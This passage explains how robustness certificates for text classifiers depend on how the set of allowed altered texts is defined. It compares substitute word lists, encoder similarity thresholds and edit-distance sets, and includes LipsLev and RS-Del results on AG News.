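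A proof of robustness covers every allowed text, including bad candidates that a search might miss. Take the 20-word text with 8 substitutes per word, and suppose that each of the 160 substitutes independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 160 are right is 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 4%. A single wrong substitute appears in one ninth of the allowed texts, or about 10¹⁸ texts. If three different words each have one wrong substitute, 30% of the allowed texts contain at least one. Only some of these texts need a different label, but the certificate requires the model to give those the original label too.

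### The set changes with the encoder

A threshold also ties the certificate to one version of one encoder. If the encoder is retrained, some texts will rise above the threshold and others fall below it, even though neither the language nor the classifier has changed. The old proof still holds for the old set of texts, but proving the same claim for the new set requires running the verification again.

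The lists that Jia and colleagues used came from word vectors and a language model, so they too depend on particular models. But once a list is saved as a file, the proof no longer depends on those models, and another team can check the same claim years later.

### In defence of thresholds and formal sets

Thresholds can still be useful for finding errors. An attack produces a list of texts that people can read, discarding the bad ones. A filter that removes most of the nonsense saves them much of that work, even if it lets some antonyms through. But a certificate based on the same threshold doesn't give people a list of texts to check and correct.

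A stronger defence of similarity thresholds is that every formal specification has to use a stand-in for meaning. A proof needs a set defined in terms of strings or vectors, and no one has a formal definition of meaning. Casadio and colleagues say that a precise definition of similar meaning may be out of reach, since similarity of meaning is partly subjective and depends on context. It would therefore be unfair to reject a threshold merely because it is a stand-in.

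A list of allowed substitutes is much easier to check than a region of vectors or a similarity threshold, because a person can read the list. Someone could read the 160 substitutes for a 20-word text in a few minutes, delete "unless" from the list for "till", and have the program prove the corrected claim. This check is incomplete because it covers each substitute separately, not the 10¹⁹ combinations, but it finds the kind of error that affects the most texts.

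A formal property also doesn't need to require the same answer for every altered text. Casadio and colleagues describe work by Welbl and colleagues, who verified that a model doesn't become more confident when someone deletes words from its input. That property can be reasonable even when the deletions change the meaning, so it doesn't need a similarity test.

### Exact sets from edit distance

Edit distance defines a set of allowed texts without an encoder, language model or word list. The set A(x) contains every string reachable from x by at most k insertions, deletions or replacements of single characters. Anyone can check whether a text belongs to it, and the answer will never change. For k = 1, a text of 100 characters in an alphabet of 50 symbols has at most 9,950 edited versions, so a program could try them all. For k = 2 there are about 50 million, which makes a proof much more attractive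 than a search.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), on which Abad Rocamora also worked, provides such proofs (Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance). Its method, LipsLev, limits how far each edit can move the classifier's output. The paper compares it with RS-Del, which takes a vote over copies of the text with randomly deleted characters. These are the results on AG News in the setting where LipsLev did best:

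| Method | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Certified for one edit | Certified for two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipsLev | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| RS-Del | 48.2% | 4.6% | 0.9% |

LipsLev was also faster, taking about 0.01 seconds rather than 1.7. But in one setting on another dataset, RS-Del certified 22.0% of texts as robust to one edit, compared with 14.7% for LipsLev.

These certificates are much weaker than a proof of robustness to paraphrase. At best, they guarantee the right topic for about two in five news stories after one typing error, and for one in seven after two errors.

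An exact set isn't necessarily a sound one either, which is why Abad Rocamora and colleagues added a rule against introducing new words in their work on CLIP. One edit turns "now" into "not", which seldom changes the topic of a news story but can reverse an instruction. Edit distance also places some antonyms closer than near-synonyms. Turning "good" into "bad" takes three edits and turning it into "great" takes four, so any limit that allows "great" also allows "bad".
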